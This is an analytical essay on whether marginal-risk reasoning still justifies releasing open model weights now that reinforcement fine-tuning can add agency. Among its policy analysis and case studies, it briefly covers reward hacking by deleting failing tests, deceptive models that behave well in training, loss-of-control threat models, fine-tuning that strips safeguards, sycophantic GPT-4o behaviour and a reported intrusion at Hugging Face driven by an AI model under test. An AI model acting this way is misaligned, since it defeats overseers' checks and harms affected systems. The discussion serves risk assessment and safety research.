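# Marginal-risk arguments for open model weights when fine-tuning can add agency

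## Open weights, predictors and agents

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Examples include Meta's Llama series, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. Governments, companies and researchers disagree about when developers should publish weights. Supporters often answer safety worries by pointing to marginal risk, which is the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do without it. They developed that argument when open models mostly answered questions and continued text. Developers now routinely train models to act as agents, which work through long tasks on a computer with little human help. Anyone who has a model's weights can attempt the same kind of training.

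### What a downloader gets

A neural network consists of layers of simple processing units, and each connection between two units has a numerical strength called a weight. Training adjusts the weights to improve the model's outputs, and the trained weights hold practically everything the model has learned. Copying the file that stores them costs almost nothing, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

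Publishing a model's weights is towards the open end of a range of access options. A company can keep a model private, offer it through a chat application, let other people's software send it requests, or let customers fine-tune it (train it further) on the company's own servers. In all of these cases the company keeps the weights. Publishing the weights still gives less access than making the model open source, because most developers of open-weight models withhold the training data and training code, and some attach restrictive licences. Someone who wants to train the model further starts from the weights, so the missing data matter less than one might expect.

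*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) lists five properties that distinguish open models from closed ones. One is broader access, since developers can rarely enforce limits on who may have the weights. Meta tried to limit access to its first LLaMA model in 2023 and failed. Another is deeper customisation. Anyone who downloads a model can compress it, remove parts of it or fine-tune it, and fine-tuning can remove its trained refusals. Closed models with a fine-tuning service have a similar weakness, but the provider decides which methods to offer. A third is that people can adapt and run the model on their own hardware, so a hospital, for instance, need not send patient records to an outside company.

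The other two properties are that a developer cannot rescind access after release and cannot monitor or moderate what people do with the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) illustrates the first with two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It cannot withdraw gpt-oss-120b this way, because that model is open-weight and has more than three million downloads a month. A hosting site such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which stops many casual users, but it cannot remove copies people have already downloaded.

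Monitoring fails for a similar reason. The provider of a closed model can see users' requests, check their identities, close their accounts and filter what passes between them and the model. Developers can publish filters alongside open weights, but as Casper and colleagues observe, a user who controls the machine can switch them off. Some oversight remains when people rent an open model from a specialised hosting company, which knows what it is running and could cooperate with the developer, but none remains when they run the model on their own computers.

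### From predicting text to getting results

Developers build a language model in stages, and the first, pretraining, uses the most computing power. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Training then raises the probability of the token that really came next. Over a text x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, the quantity to minimise is

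L(θ) = −Σ log p_θ(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1}),

where θ stands for the weights. The developer repeats this across a large part of the internet, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

The formula scores each guess against a text that already exists, and has no term for what happens after the model emits a token. Guessing well still requires a lot of knowledge, since the next line of a chemistry paper depends on chemistry. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge at this stage. The result is a predictor-like model, which mainly continues or answers text and has little tendency to pursue goals over many steps.

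Later stages of training use less computing power and change behaviour more directly. Supervised fine-tuning continues training on chosen examples. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs without example answers to learn from, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The scores can come from human judgements, as in the training that made chatbots polite, or from automatic checks, such as whether a sum is correct. Reinforcement fine-tuning trains a finished model further by rewarding the results of its attempts at tasks.

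Suppose an online shop's software charges the wrong total whenever a basket contains a discount. If someone asks a predictor-like model how to fix this, it writes what a programmer might post on a forum, saying that the code rounds the price before it applies the discount and that the two lines should be swapped. This may well be right, but the model has no way to check.

Now give the same model a copy of the shop's code, with commands for opening files, editing them and running the tests, and let it make sixteen attempts. Each attempt is a chain of actions that ends with the tests passing, for a reward of 1, or failing, for a reward of 0. The training algorithm adjusts the weights so that the choices made in successful attempts become more likely and those made in failed attempts less likely. Then it moves on to the next bug, and to thousands more. Nobody shows the model what a good repair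 looks like. The quantity to maximise is the expected reward over whole attempts,

J(θ) = E[R(τ)], with τ drawn from π_θ,

where τ is one attempt from start to finish and π_θ is the model's way of choosing actions. A dull early step, such as rerunning a test to see exactly where it breaks, can now earn credit for a success thirty steps later. So can a trick. If the model is able to delete the failing test, and the environment does not guard against that, deletion earns the same reward as a repair.

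*Beyond Pipelines* (2025), a survey of methods for training models to act as agents, describes the model as changing from a "passive imitator" to an "active explorer", because it now generates its own training data by acting. The survey reduces these methods to a base model, a learning algorithm, and a task environment with tools and rewards. An open-weight release supplies the base model, which is the most expensive of the three to make.

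Besides using reinforcement learning, developers train models to act by fine-tuning them on records of completed tasks, including tool calls, checks and corrected mistakes. The model learns from these records to "plan, act, verify, and recover", in the words of *AI Agent Systems* (2026). Such imitation needs someone to supply the records, whereas reinforcement learning needs only tasks whose results a program can score.

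### What the word "agent" runs together

Agency is a matter of degree. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, name four characteristics that make a system more agentic, especially in combination: the extent to which it can reach a goal without being told how, affects the world directly without a human in between, behaves as if built for a particular objective, and makes decisions that depend on one another over time. In their example of a literature review, a search engine leaves the user to choose the queries, read the papers and write the text. A more agentic system takes the topic and returns the review, so the user no longer decides which papers to include. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) notes that the field has no agreed scale for agency and proposes levels from a single automated task to full autonomy.

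Agency is a model's ability and tendency to pursue a goal through many actions, adjusting to their results, and a model can have more or less of it. But people use the word for what a model knows, how long it can sustain a task, and whether it tends to pursue goals at all, and these can vary independently.

Knowledge is the most familiar of these. The predictor-like model in the shop example may contain exact knowledge of what causes the wrong totals but still be unable to complete a repair.

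A long-horizon agent is a model, with its tools, that can complete a task of many dependent steps with little human help. Whether a model can do this depends heavily on its error rate. If a task has 100 dependent steps and the model gets each one right 99 percent of the time, with no chance to correct errors, it finishes about 37 percent of the time. At 99.9 percent per step, it finishes about 90 percent of the time. A small gain in reliability, or a modest ability to notice and correct mistakes, can therefore turn a model that usually fails at long tasks into one that usually completes them, without any new knowledge of the subject.

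The tendency to pursue goals is harder to isolate, because a failed task may show a lack of skill or a failure to use it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, found a way to separate the two. In one of their tasks a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using a noisy measuring tool that it could apply as often as it liked. They first tested how well the model could estimate a block's height when that was its only job, and worked out from this how tall a tower it could build if it used its skill fully. Goal-directedness is then the share of the possible improvement over random choice that the model achieves:

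GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of skill − random result).

Suppose random choice gives towers of 15 centimetres on average, and full use of the model's measuring skill would give 17. If the model builds 16, its score is one half. A model that measures badly can still score 1 by making full use of the skill it has.

Most of the models that Everitt and colleagues tested in spring 2025 fell short of full goal-directedness on at least some tasks, often because they took too few measurements. Prompts urging them to try harder helped only somewhat. The models are now old and their scores dated, but the distinction between capability and goal-directedness is still useful, because a capable model can fail to use skills that further training might bring into use.

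Their measure concerns only an assigned goal. Success at tasks is poor evidence of whether a model has picked up other goals in training. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that a system with misaligned objectives may look competent and helpful because helpful behaviour serves those objectives.

Reinforcement fine-tuning need not change all of these equally. It might add little knowledge but a lot of persistence. Researchers are still working out what it does even within a single task. *Reach or Solve?* (2026) separates two ways it might improve on imitation: reaching more useful situations (opening the right file) and acting better once there (writing the right correction).

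### Agency in the software and agency in the weights

Developers can also make a model act as an agent without further training by wrapping it in scaffolding, ordinary software that lets it plan, use tools and keep working. The simplest scaffold is a loop that puts the goal and the history so far in the prompt, has the model generate the next action, carries out that action, adds the result to the history and repeats. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, note that this works even with a model fresh from pretraining. When the prompt includes the goals, the model outputs what a person with those goals would presumably have written next.

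In that arrangement, the loop supplies the persistence, and without it the model is only a text predictor. Agency trained into the weights is copied with the file, so anyone who downloads the modified model gets it without repeating the training. Most working agents combine trained agency with a loop, because a model trained to use tools still needs software that provides them.

Scaffolding also works on closed models, but their provider can monitor the traffic and cut it off. For scaffolding, open weights mainly remove that oversight. They change more for training, because anyone who has the weights can use any method, reward any result, and publish the derivative model.

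### The safety case for predictors

Some researchers would rather not build general-purpose agents. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues argue that the danger of losing control of an AI system requires three things: intelligence, the means to act on the world ("affordances"), and goal-directedness. Goals are a problem because almost any goal gives a capable system a reason to preserve itself and gain resources, and nobody knows how to specify goals reliably. Removing one of the three should remove most of the danger. Their proposal, "Scientist AI", would generate theories about the world and estimate the probability that an answer is true. For each question the training objective has one correct probability, so the system has no freedom to choose an answer for its effect on events.

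Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) make a related argument about existing language models in *Conditioning Predictive Models*. They worry about deceptive models, which behave well in training only because this serves some other goal. Training tends to favour simple solutions, and "satisfy human preferences" takes a long description. A model with a short goal of its own, which works out during training what its trainers want to see, might therefore be the simpler solution. "Predict the next token" is already short once the model has a good picture of the world, so deception has less of an advantage. Pretraining also doesn't directly reward results far in the future.

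Neither group thinks ordinary pretrained models are simply safe. Bengio and colleagues stress that a model trained on human text imitates people, who have goals and sometimes lie, so their Scientist AI is designed differently from a language model. Hubinger and colleagues add that a good predictor of people must contain machinery for long-range planning, since people plan. Reinforcement fine-tuning might repurpose that machinery to drive the model's own outputs, or the model might remain a predictor, now of the kind of text that earns reward. Hubinger and colleagues leave this open, but they suggest ways to keep a fine-tuned model closer to a predictor, such as mixing pretraining back in or penalising drift from the original model.

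All such precautions depend on the person doing the training. Hubinger and colleagues concede that a careless user could easily circumvent their approach. Bengio and colleagues say that someone could turn even a Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to reach a goal and carrying out the answers. To prevent this, they propose a guardrail model that blocks dangerous requests, along with security around the system and legal controls. The guardrail is a filter, however, and anyone running the downloaded weights on their own machine can remove it.

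When anyone can modify a model, a single company no longer decides for everyone how it should behave, which Kapoor and colleagues count among the benefits of openness. Outside researchers also need the weights for several kinds of safety work. But a developer who publishes a predictor-like model can't control whether other people use reinforcement learning to turn it into a long-horizon agent. Whether judging the release by the risk it adds still favours publication depends partly on what models those people already have. The release may add little risk if they could do the same training on a comparable model, but it may add a great deal if they could not, even where the published model itself does nothing alarming.

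## What marginal risk means and how it supports open release

The marginal risk of a release is the expected harm in a world where the developer publishes the weights, minus the expected harm in a comparison world where it does not:

M = E[H | release] − E[H | comparison case].

"Expected" means that each possible harm counts in proportion to its probability. The comparison case is the baseline, and M means little unless the baseline is stated. Suppose online fraud costs a country £100 million a year and would cost £104 million if a certain model were public, so the marginal risk is £4 million a year. If the baseline is instead a world without modern AI, in which fraud costs £70 million a year, the marginal risk of the same release is £34 million, most of it due to models that people already use.

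### How it differs from related measures

Absolute risk is the total expected harm, or £104 million in the example. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) explain in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* why marginal risk is usually easier to measure. Catastrophes are rare and depend on circumstances, so nobody can estimate their total probability well, but evaluators can still compare two models. However, they can know the marginal risk quite precisely without knowing whether the total is tolerable. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) adds that marginal risk should be stated as an amount rather than a percentage, because a 5 percent rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5 percent rise in shark attack deaths.

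Uplift is the help a model gives to one user. Researchers measure it by setting people a task, giving some of them the model and the others only the internet, and comparing the results. An early dispute over biological weapons was about whether anyone had made that comparison. In October 2023 Gopal and colleagues at MIT reported on what a malicious user could learn from open language models about making pandemic viruses, and urged policymakers to stop model weights from spreading. They did not check how much the same user could find online. OpenAI and the research institute RAND each ran that comparison in early 2024. According to Kapoor and colleagues, neither found that people with a language model did significantly better than people with only the internet. But in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to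 new models because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices.

Even a well-measured uplift is only one ingredient of marginal risk. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) splits the expected harm from each route to an attack into three factors,

expected harm = N × P × h,

where N is the number of attempts in a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds and h is the harm if it does. Marginal risk is the change in this product, added up over all the routes. An uplift experiment bears mainly on P. A model that helps each user a great deal adds no marginal risk if they all had an equally helpful one already, while a small uplift can add a lot if it reaches many more people.

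The same paper proposes a multiplier for how a developer releases a model, with public access through the developer's own servers set at 1. Open weights can score above 1 because users can modify them freely and build them into autonomous tools. A single multiplier is crude, because it scales the danger of every kind of attack equally and so cannot describe a release that makes one kind much more dangerous without changing the others.

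Marginal risk is also narrower than a full assessment of a release's harms and benefits. Harm that defenders prevent with the model is counted in the first term of M, so M can be negative. But M excludes gains to research, privacy or competition, which may make a release worthwhile even when its marginal risk is positive.

### Why think at the margin

If a developer's model is no better than one that anybody can already download, keeping its weights private doesn't improve safety, because criminals will use the other model. Any harm from withholding the weights then has no safety benefit to offset it. For example, a researcher who needed this particular model for an experiment goes without it, as does a firm that wanted an alternative supplier. Someone who looked only at absolute risk would see a dangerous capability and might not notice that withholding the model doesn't reduce the danger.

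If the substitute were perfect for everyone, the researcher and the firm could use it too, and withholding the weights would do little harm. The argument is strongest when people who would do harm have substitutes that people who would do good lack. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) works out this case. A hostile state or an organised criminal group may be able to steal weights, train a copy on a hosted model's answers, buy access through intermediaries or use a comparable foreign model, while a small security team often can't do any of these.

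Commey treats the time until each group finds an adequate substitute as random, with a constant rate λ. If a release gives group i a capability worth q_i, the amount it has added by time t, compared with withholding, is on average

ΔC_i(t) = q_i · e^(−λ_i t).

The exponential is the probability that the group would still have no substitute. With Commey's illustrative rates, sophisticated adversaries would wait about 1.05 years on average for a substitute, and defenders about 1.43 years. If the capability is worth the same amount q to both, then after one year release has added 0.39q to the adversaries and 0.50q to the defenders. Opportunists, who would misuse a free download but never look for a substitute, gain almost all of q.

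The ordering reverses if adversaries take five years on average and defenders eight months, because release then adds 0.82q to the adversaries after a year and only 0.22q to the defenders. Nobody has measured the real rates, as Commey acknowledges, so the model cannot show which case holds for a given release.

When a hostile state already has a substitute, its capability is the same under either policy and drops out of the comparison. Publishing the weights with default safeguards then beats keeping control if

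Δb + Δh_D − Δm > ρ · ΔI.

Here Δh_D is the harm that defenders prevent each year with the model, Δb is the other yearly benefits, Δm is the extra yearly misuse by opportunists, and ΔI is a one-time loss from being unable to recall the weights. The discount rate ρ converts that one-time loss into a yearly one. Suppose defenders prevent 3 units of harm, other benefits are 1, extra misuse is 2, the one-time loss is 4 and ρ is 0.35. The left side is 2 and the right side is 1.4, so release is better. If extra misuse rises to 3, withholding is better, although the state is no stronger in either case.

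Some critics reject marginal reasoning altogether. The LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs* argues that the concept excuses risks nobody should take. An exchange below the post discusses how small one developer's share of the risk can look. Suppose three developers each have an independent 80 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does so is 99.2 percent, and it falls to 96 percent if any one developer is removed. Each can therefore truthfully report a marginal risk of about three percentage points. Williams and colleagues compare this reasoning to a case in which a worker is exposed to asbestos in five mines, and exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine's operator could argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but courts in some jurisdictions would hold all five liable.

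These examples show that a low marginal risk does not make a developer blameless or the total risk acceptable. Still, if one developer held back, the chance of catastrophe would be 96 percent. A government that can bind all three developers can affect the whole 99.2 percent. The US telecommunications agency, the NTIA, took a middle course in its 2024 report on open weights. It used marginal analysis so that regulators would not restrict open models more tightly than closed ones with a similar balance of risks and benefits, but it warned that distributing an unsafe system is not wise just because equally unsafe ones already exist.

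### The 2024 framework

Kapoor, Bommasani and their co-authors gave the idea its most influential form in the 2024 paper that also listed the distinctive properties of open models. They adapted a method from computer security, in which analysts describe an attack from start to finish before deciding what to defend. For each kind of misuse, their framework has six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out, how, and with what resources.
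2. Describe the existing risk, meaning how much of this harm people face without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters or laws against abusive images.
4. Give evidence of marginal risk, meaning what open models add in the face of those defences, compared with closed models or older technology.
5. Judge how easily people could defend against the added risk with new or improved measures, some of which may themselves use open models.
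6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, for example about how fast capabilities will improve or attackers adapt.

Kapoor and colleagues scored seven earlier studies against these steps, one for each kind of misuse commonly cited against open models, and found six incomplete. Hazell's 2023 study of personalised scam emails described the threat clearly but did not examine whether a language model would help scammers get past email filters. Musser's 2023 study of disinformation showed that models make propaganda cheaper to write, but left out the cost of distributing it through fake accounts, which is probably larger. Only the 2023 study by Thiel and colleagues, on child sexual abuse material, was complete. They found that less than 1 percent of the material on the forums they examined was photorealistic and computer-generated, described the legal and technical defences, and traced most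 of the computer-generated images to Stable Diffusion, an open image model.

The danger described in an incomplete study may still be real. Kapoor and colleagues say only that six of the seven studies, taken alone, do not demonstrate an increased marginal risk. The missing evidence does not prove that open models are safe, either.

They then applied the framework to two cases themselves. The first was automated vulnerability detection, which uses software to find security flaws in other software. Attackers already had tools for this, including fuzzers, which feed a program unusual inputs until something breaks. Defenders had the same tools, along with layered protections and programmes that pay outsiders to report flaws. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that anyone had used an open model maliciously for this purpose. Closed models offered little extra protection, since a request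 to find flaws in code looks the same whether it comes from an attacker or the code's owner. ChatGPT and the open model Llama 2 both spotted the same memory error in a sample of code. Defenders could also use the models, and they had better access to their own systems than attackers did. The researchers concluded that the marginal risk was low.

The second case was digitally altered intimate images of people who had not consented to them. This harm also existed before open models. People had long made such images with Photoshop, and by 2020 a Telegram bot had produced more than 100,000 of them, all of women. But open image models let people fine-tune a generator on one particular person, and once somebody shared the result, users with no technical skill could run it. Many of the models fit on a laptop or a phone, and users can easily bypass their safeguards. Platforms can take images down,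 but the images also spread through anonymous and encrypted channels. The authors found a considerable marginal risk and no easy defence.

The first verdict depended on three stated assumptions: that defenders would keep their better access to tools, that they would invest in using them, and that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically as models improved. All three need checking again now that models can act on what they find. Commey describes a break-in at Hugging Face, disclosed in July 2026, that was driven mainly by an unreleased OpenAI research model during internal cybersecurity tests. That model was closed, so the incident is not evidence about the marginal risk of open weights, but it does show that by 2026 an assessment of AI and hacking had to cover carrying out an intrusion as well as finding a flaw.

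Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge several limits of their framework. It has no method for weighing the marginal benefits of openness against the marginal risk, and it does not account for what society loses when a developer keeps a model closed. It covers only known risks. It can show that model developers and social media platforms need to coordinate, but it cannot make them do so. In a footnote, they exclude scenarios in which AI systems take over. In a summary for general readers, they caution that minimal marginal risk today is not conclusive evidence about the future.

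The framework can also cover models modified after release. Later fine-tuning fits most naturally in step 4, the evidence of marginal risk. The case of intimate images already includes it there, because much of the added harm came from modified models. Step 6 can cover modifications that nobody has made yet. Kapoor and colleagues criticize Gopal's biosecurity study at that step, partly for not examining whether current models were capable enough for fine-tuning on biological data to matter. An analyst could treat reinforcement fine-tuning the same way, asking in step 4 what agents people have already trained from similar weights and in step 6 what they might train next. The threat description in step 1 would then need to distinguish the person who trains an agent from the person who downloads and misuses it.

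### The argument in five premises

Meta, Microsoft, Mozilla and GitHub all urged the NTIA to judge open models by their marginal risk, and so did the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which works on biological threats. The software company Databricks went further and concluded that the benefits substantially outweigh the marginal risks, even for the most advanced models. The NTIA recommended that the government not restrict open weights "at this time", but monitor them and stay ready to act.

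To get from marginal risk to a decision to publish, a supporter needs five premises:

1. The assessment covers what people will actually run.
2. The baseline is the right one.
3. Comparable models are available, or soon will be, without this release.
4. The harms counted are the ones that matter.
5. The benefits of release exceed the added harm.

If all five hold, publishing the weights is better than withholding them. Added agency makes each of them harder to establish.

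The marginal-risk argument depends on the assessment covering what people will run, which for open weights includes derivative models as well as the original. Casper and colleagues report that users have fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Researchers have also elicited harmful capabilities from models that seemed relatively safe as published. Removing refusals mainly changes which requests a model will comply with. Reinforcement fine-tuning might also let it finish longer tasks, in which case testing the published predictor-like model could miss most of the danger. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore says that a worst-case assessment must include malicious fine-tuning, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) similarly says that a comparison on release day does not establish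 how much harm may follow.

Developers rarely test this thoroughly. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four evaluation practices the paper proposes, and most met none. Whether these missing evaluations matter for agency depends on how much agency outsiders can add, and at what cost.

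The choice of baseline can determine how much marginal risk an evaluator finds. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates comparison with a world of roughly 2023 technology from comparison with the most risk-enabling models already available, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that a shifting baseline can hide growth in total risk. Agency also complicates the comparison, because training only the new model to act will exaggerate what the release adds, and training only its rivals will understate it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI's researchers compared gpt-oss with three open models and with a version of the closed model o3 trained not to refuse. They also tested a commercial research tool, apparently built on DeepSeek's R1, to estimate how much an existing open model might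 gain from fine-tuning or scaffolding with a browser.

Supporters rely most on the premise that comparable models are or soon will be available. Those models must be comparable for the task at hand. Commey notes that a model may be an adequate substitute for finding software flaws but not for autonomous intrusion. Two predictor-like models with similar scores on a knowledge test might therefore differ greatly in how well they respond to training as agents. They might also respond almost identically, in which case the premise would hold. Hardware matters too. The developer of the open model Kimi K3 recommends at least 64 specialised chips, so many people who could download the model could not run it, let alone retrain it.

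A new release may add risk even if a comparable model already exists. Williams and colleagues list three conditions for misuse risk to stay the same when a company relaxes its protections to match a rival's: bad actors must know about the rival model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both together. They think the last condition is unlikely to hold, since models have different strengths. It may be even less likely to hold for agents if one model can plan a task and hand parts of it to another. The words "soon will be" also let companies count models they expect from competitors. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that each company may then behave recklessly partly because it assumes the others will.

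The obvious harms from a text predictor are those in which a person reads an answer and acts on it. An agent can change the other factors in the formula for expected harm. One person can run many copies at once, which raises the number of attempts, and an agent that notices its own mistakes may raise the chance that each attempt succeeds. An uplift experiment with one volunteer and one chat window would capture little of this. Agents can also cause harm that no user intended, which is hard to fit into the usual subtraction of baseline risk. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) observes that loss-of-control scenarios have no baseline in the ordinary sense. Even so, an agent that fails at most long tasks may add little to either kind of harm, so the marginal risk depends on how reliable derivative models become.

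The fifth premise turns an estimate of risk into a decision, a step the 2024 framework does not help with. Commey's model weighs the two sides by comparing four policies: keeping the model under the developer's control, giving selected defenders a head start before publication, publishing the weights with removable safeguards, and publishing them with minimal restrictions. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, publication with safeguards came out best in 43.6 percent, the head start in 31.3 percent, developer control in 18.3 percent and minimal restriction in 6.8 percent. These shares depend on the ranges Commey chose and are not probabilities. How they vary with the assumptions is more useful. Developer control was best in only 2.5 percent of the cases in the lowest quarter of the range for opportunistic misuse, but in 38.2 percent of those in the highest quarter.

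Reinforcement fine-tuning could push a release towards the high end of that range if skilled people train agents and share them with opportunists who could not have made them. The same training could also produce agents that find and repair flaws, which would increase the benefit to defenders. Commey's equations have no separate term for capability that other people add after release, so anyone using them would first have to estimate its effect on attackers and defenders.

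## How much agency third parties can add by reinforcement learning

Developers can make an existing model a much better agent without repeating its pretraining. The Chinese company Z.ai did so with GLM-5.3, released in August 2026. According to Z.ai's model card *GLM-5.3* (2026), the model has the same base as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, and every gain comes from post-training, the stages after pretraining. Comparing the two models therefore shows how much post-training can add.

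### The same base model, trained further

| Test | What the model has to do | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Share of the gap to 100 closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | Complete hard tasks on a command line | 4.6 | 28.3 | 25% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Complete easier tasks of the same kind | 81.0 | 88.2 | 38% |
| SWE-Marathon | Finish long software projects | 19.4 | 42.5 | 29% |
| CyberGym | Find security flaws | 77.2 | 84.5 | 32% |
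| ExploitBench | Turn security flaws into working attacks | 24.4 | 54.4 | 40% |
| HLE with tools | Answer expert-level questions | 54.7 | 62.5 | 17% |

Several of the largest raw gains came on tasks that need long sequences of actions. On Terminal-Bench 3.0, where an agent works alone for up to 600 turns and ten hours, GLM-5.3 scored six times as high as GLM-5.2. It gained 7.8 points on HLE, an exam that depends more on knowledge.

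Part of this contrast reflects how much room each test left for improvement. GLM-5.2 already scored 81 on the older Terminal-Bench 2.1, where GLM-5.3 gained slightly less than it did on HLE. The last column therefore divides each gain by the distance between GLM-5.2's score and 100. HLE still shows the smallest improvement, but the difference is smaller. HLE with tools also tests more than knowledge, since looking up an answer can take several steps.

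The model's ability to attack software grew especially fast. GLM-5.3 completed 130 of the 869 tasks in ExploitGym within a six-hour limit, while GLM-5.2 completed 39. Z.ai writes that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected" as it scaled up post-training. If the company that built the base model underestimated how fast this ability would grow, other developers may well underestimate what outsiders will get from the weights they publish.

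Z.ai ran most of these tests itself. In a separate set of coding tasks, Ruby on Rails (2026), the project behind a widely used web framework, scored GLM-5.2 at 67 percent and GLM-5.3 at 79 percent, a smaller but clear gain.

This evidence does not establish what third parties could do, because Z.ai had built the base model and could draw on its own data, tools and staff. Its model card does not separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of other post-training. GLM-5.2 was also already a capable agent, so the comparison shows an improvement to an existing agent, which may be easier than making an agent out of a predictor-like model.

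### When an outsider does the training

Cursor, which makes a code editor, built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model with 1.04 trillion parameters. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two main phases of training. In the first, Cursor continued pretraining on a large body of text, mostly code, extended the length of text the model could handle, and finished with a short round of supervised fine-tuning. It then used large-scale reinforcement learning on coding tasks.

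For the second phase, Cursor simulated sessions in its editor. The model could read and edit files, run commands, and search the code and the web, and it earned rewards for correct, concise code that followed good engineering practice. When a task exceeded the amount of text the model could take in at once, the model wrote a summary and continued from it. The final reward applied to the summaries as well as the actions, so the model learned to write summaries that helped it finish the task.

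Cursor then ran both models in its own software. The largest gain was on CursorBench, a set of tasks from its engineers' real work and the test that most resembles the training. Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0 on it and Composer 2 scored 61.3. The score rose from 47.3 to 61.7 on Terminal-Bench, and from 65.1 to 73.7 on SWE-bench Multilingual, which consists of reported bugs in public code. Moonshot had reported higher scores for Kimi K2.5 in its own set-up, with 50.8 on Terminal-Bench and 73.0 on SWE-bench Multilingual. Compared with Moonshot's figures, Composer 2's gain on SWE-bench Multilingual is only 0.7 points.

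Kimi K2.5 was already far from a pure predictor. It fixed about two thirds of the bugs on SWE-bench Multilingual, so it could already use tools and work through a task. The published scores don't show how much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning, because Cursor reports only the combined effect of both training phases.

Using a smaller Qwen model, Cursor tested how continued pretraining affects later reinforcement learning. It gave three copies different amounts of continued pretraining, fine-tuned each on the same small dataset, and then put all three through identical reinforcement learning. The copies that predicted code better before reinforcement learning earned higher rewards after it. Publishing a better predictor may therefore let other people train better agents from it.

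INTELLECT-3 started much closer to a pure predictor. Prime Intellect trained it from the base checkpoint of GLM-4.5-Air, a 106-billion-parameter model, from before Z.ai's own post-training (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025, *INTELLECT-3*). The company first trained it on more than 200 billion tokens of worked examples in reasoning and conversation, many generated by DeepSeek's R1. A smaller supervised stage then taught the model to use tools and keep track of long tasks. Finally, the company applied reinforcement learning to problems in mathematics, programming, science and logic, along with web research and software repair, where an attempt could run to 200 turns.

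The resulting model beat Z.ai's finished version of GLM-4.5-Air on all six tests that Senghaas and colleagues report. For example, it scored 88.0 against 82.0 on a 2025 mathematics competition and 69.3 against 61.5 on a set of programming problems. So an outside company can do all the post-training on a base checkpoint and get better results than the original developer. However, the six tests cover reasoning, knowledge and self-contained programming problems. None measures how well the model completes long tasks, and there are no scores for the base checkpoint to show how much post-training improved it.

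Senghaas and colleagues trained a smaller model specifically as an agent, to check their web-research tasks. They gave a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model 884 demonstrations and then 122 steps of reinforcement learning, during which its average reward rose. That model, too, had already learned to follow instructions.

None of these projects shows an outsider turning a predictor-like model into a long-horizon agent and measuring the result from start to finish. But each step appears in at least one of them, and none of the methods obviously requires being the original developer. Anyone releasing model weights would be rash to assume that outsiders can't carry out the whole process.

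### Does training create abilities or surface them?

Researchers disagree about what reinforcement learning contributes in such projects. It may give a model abilities that the base model lacked, or it may only make the model use its existing abilities more reliably. They usually test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k tries. If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each try, its chance of solving it at least once is

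1 − (1 − p)^k.

A base model that solves a problem 2 percent of the time will almost always fail on a single try, but it has a 92 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 128 tries. If training raises its success rate to 60 percent, success on a single try will look like a new ability, although the base model could already solve the problem.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with few tries, but the base models overtook them when both had many. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percent more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 tries. To rule out lucky guesses, they read the base model's reasoning on the hardest school-arithmetic problems it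 had solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 out of 25. They concluded that reinforcement learning made good solutions more frequent but reduced the range of problems the model could solve.

This might happen because the algorithm learns from the model's own attempts. As *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out, a problem that the model never solves provides no success to reinforce. The software behind INTELLECT-3 discards such problems during training because the model learns nothing from them. Training on problems of gradually increasing difficulty may get around this, since the model can learn from the easier ones first.

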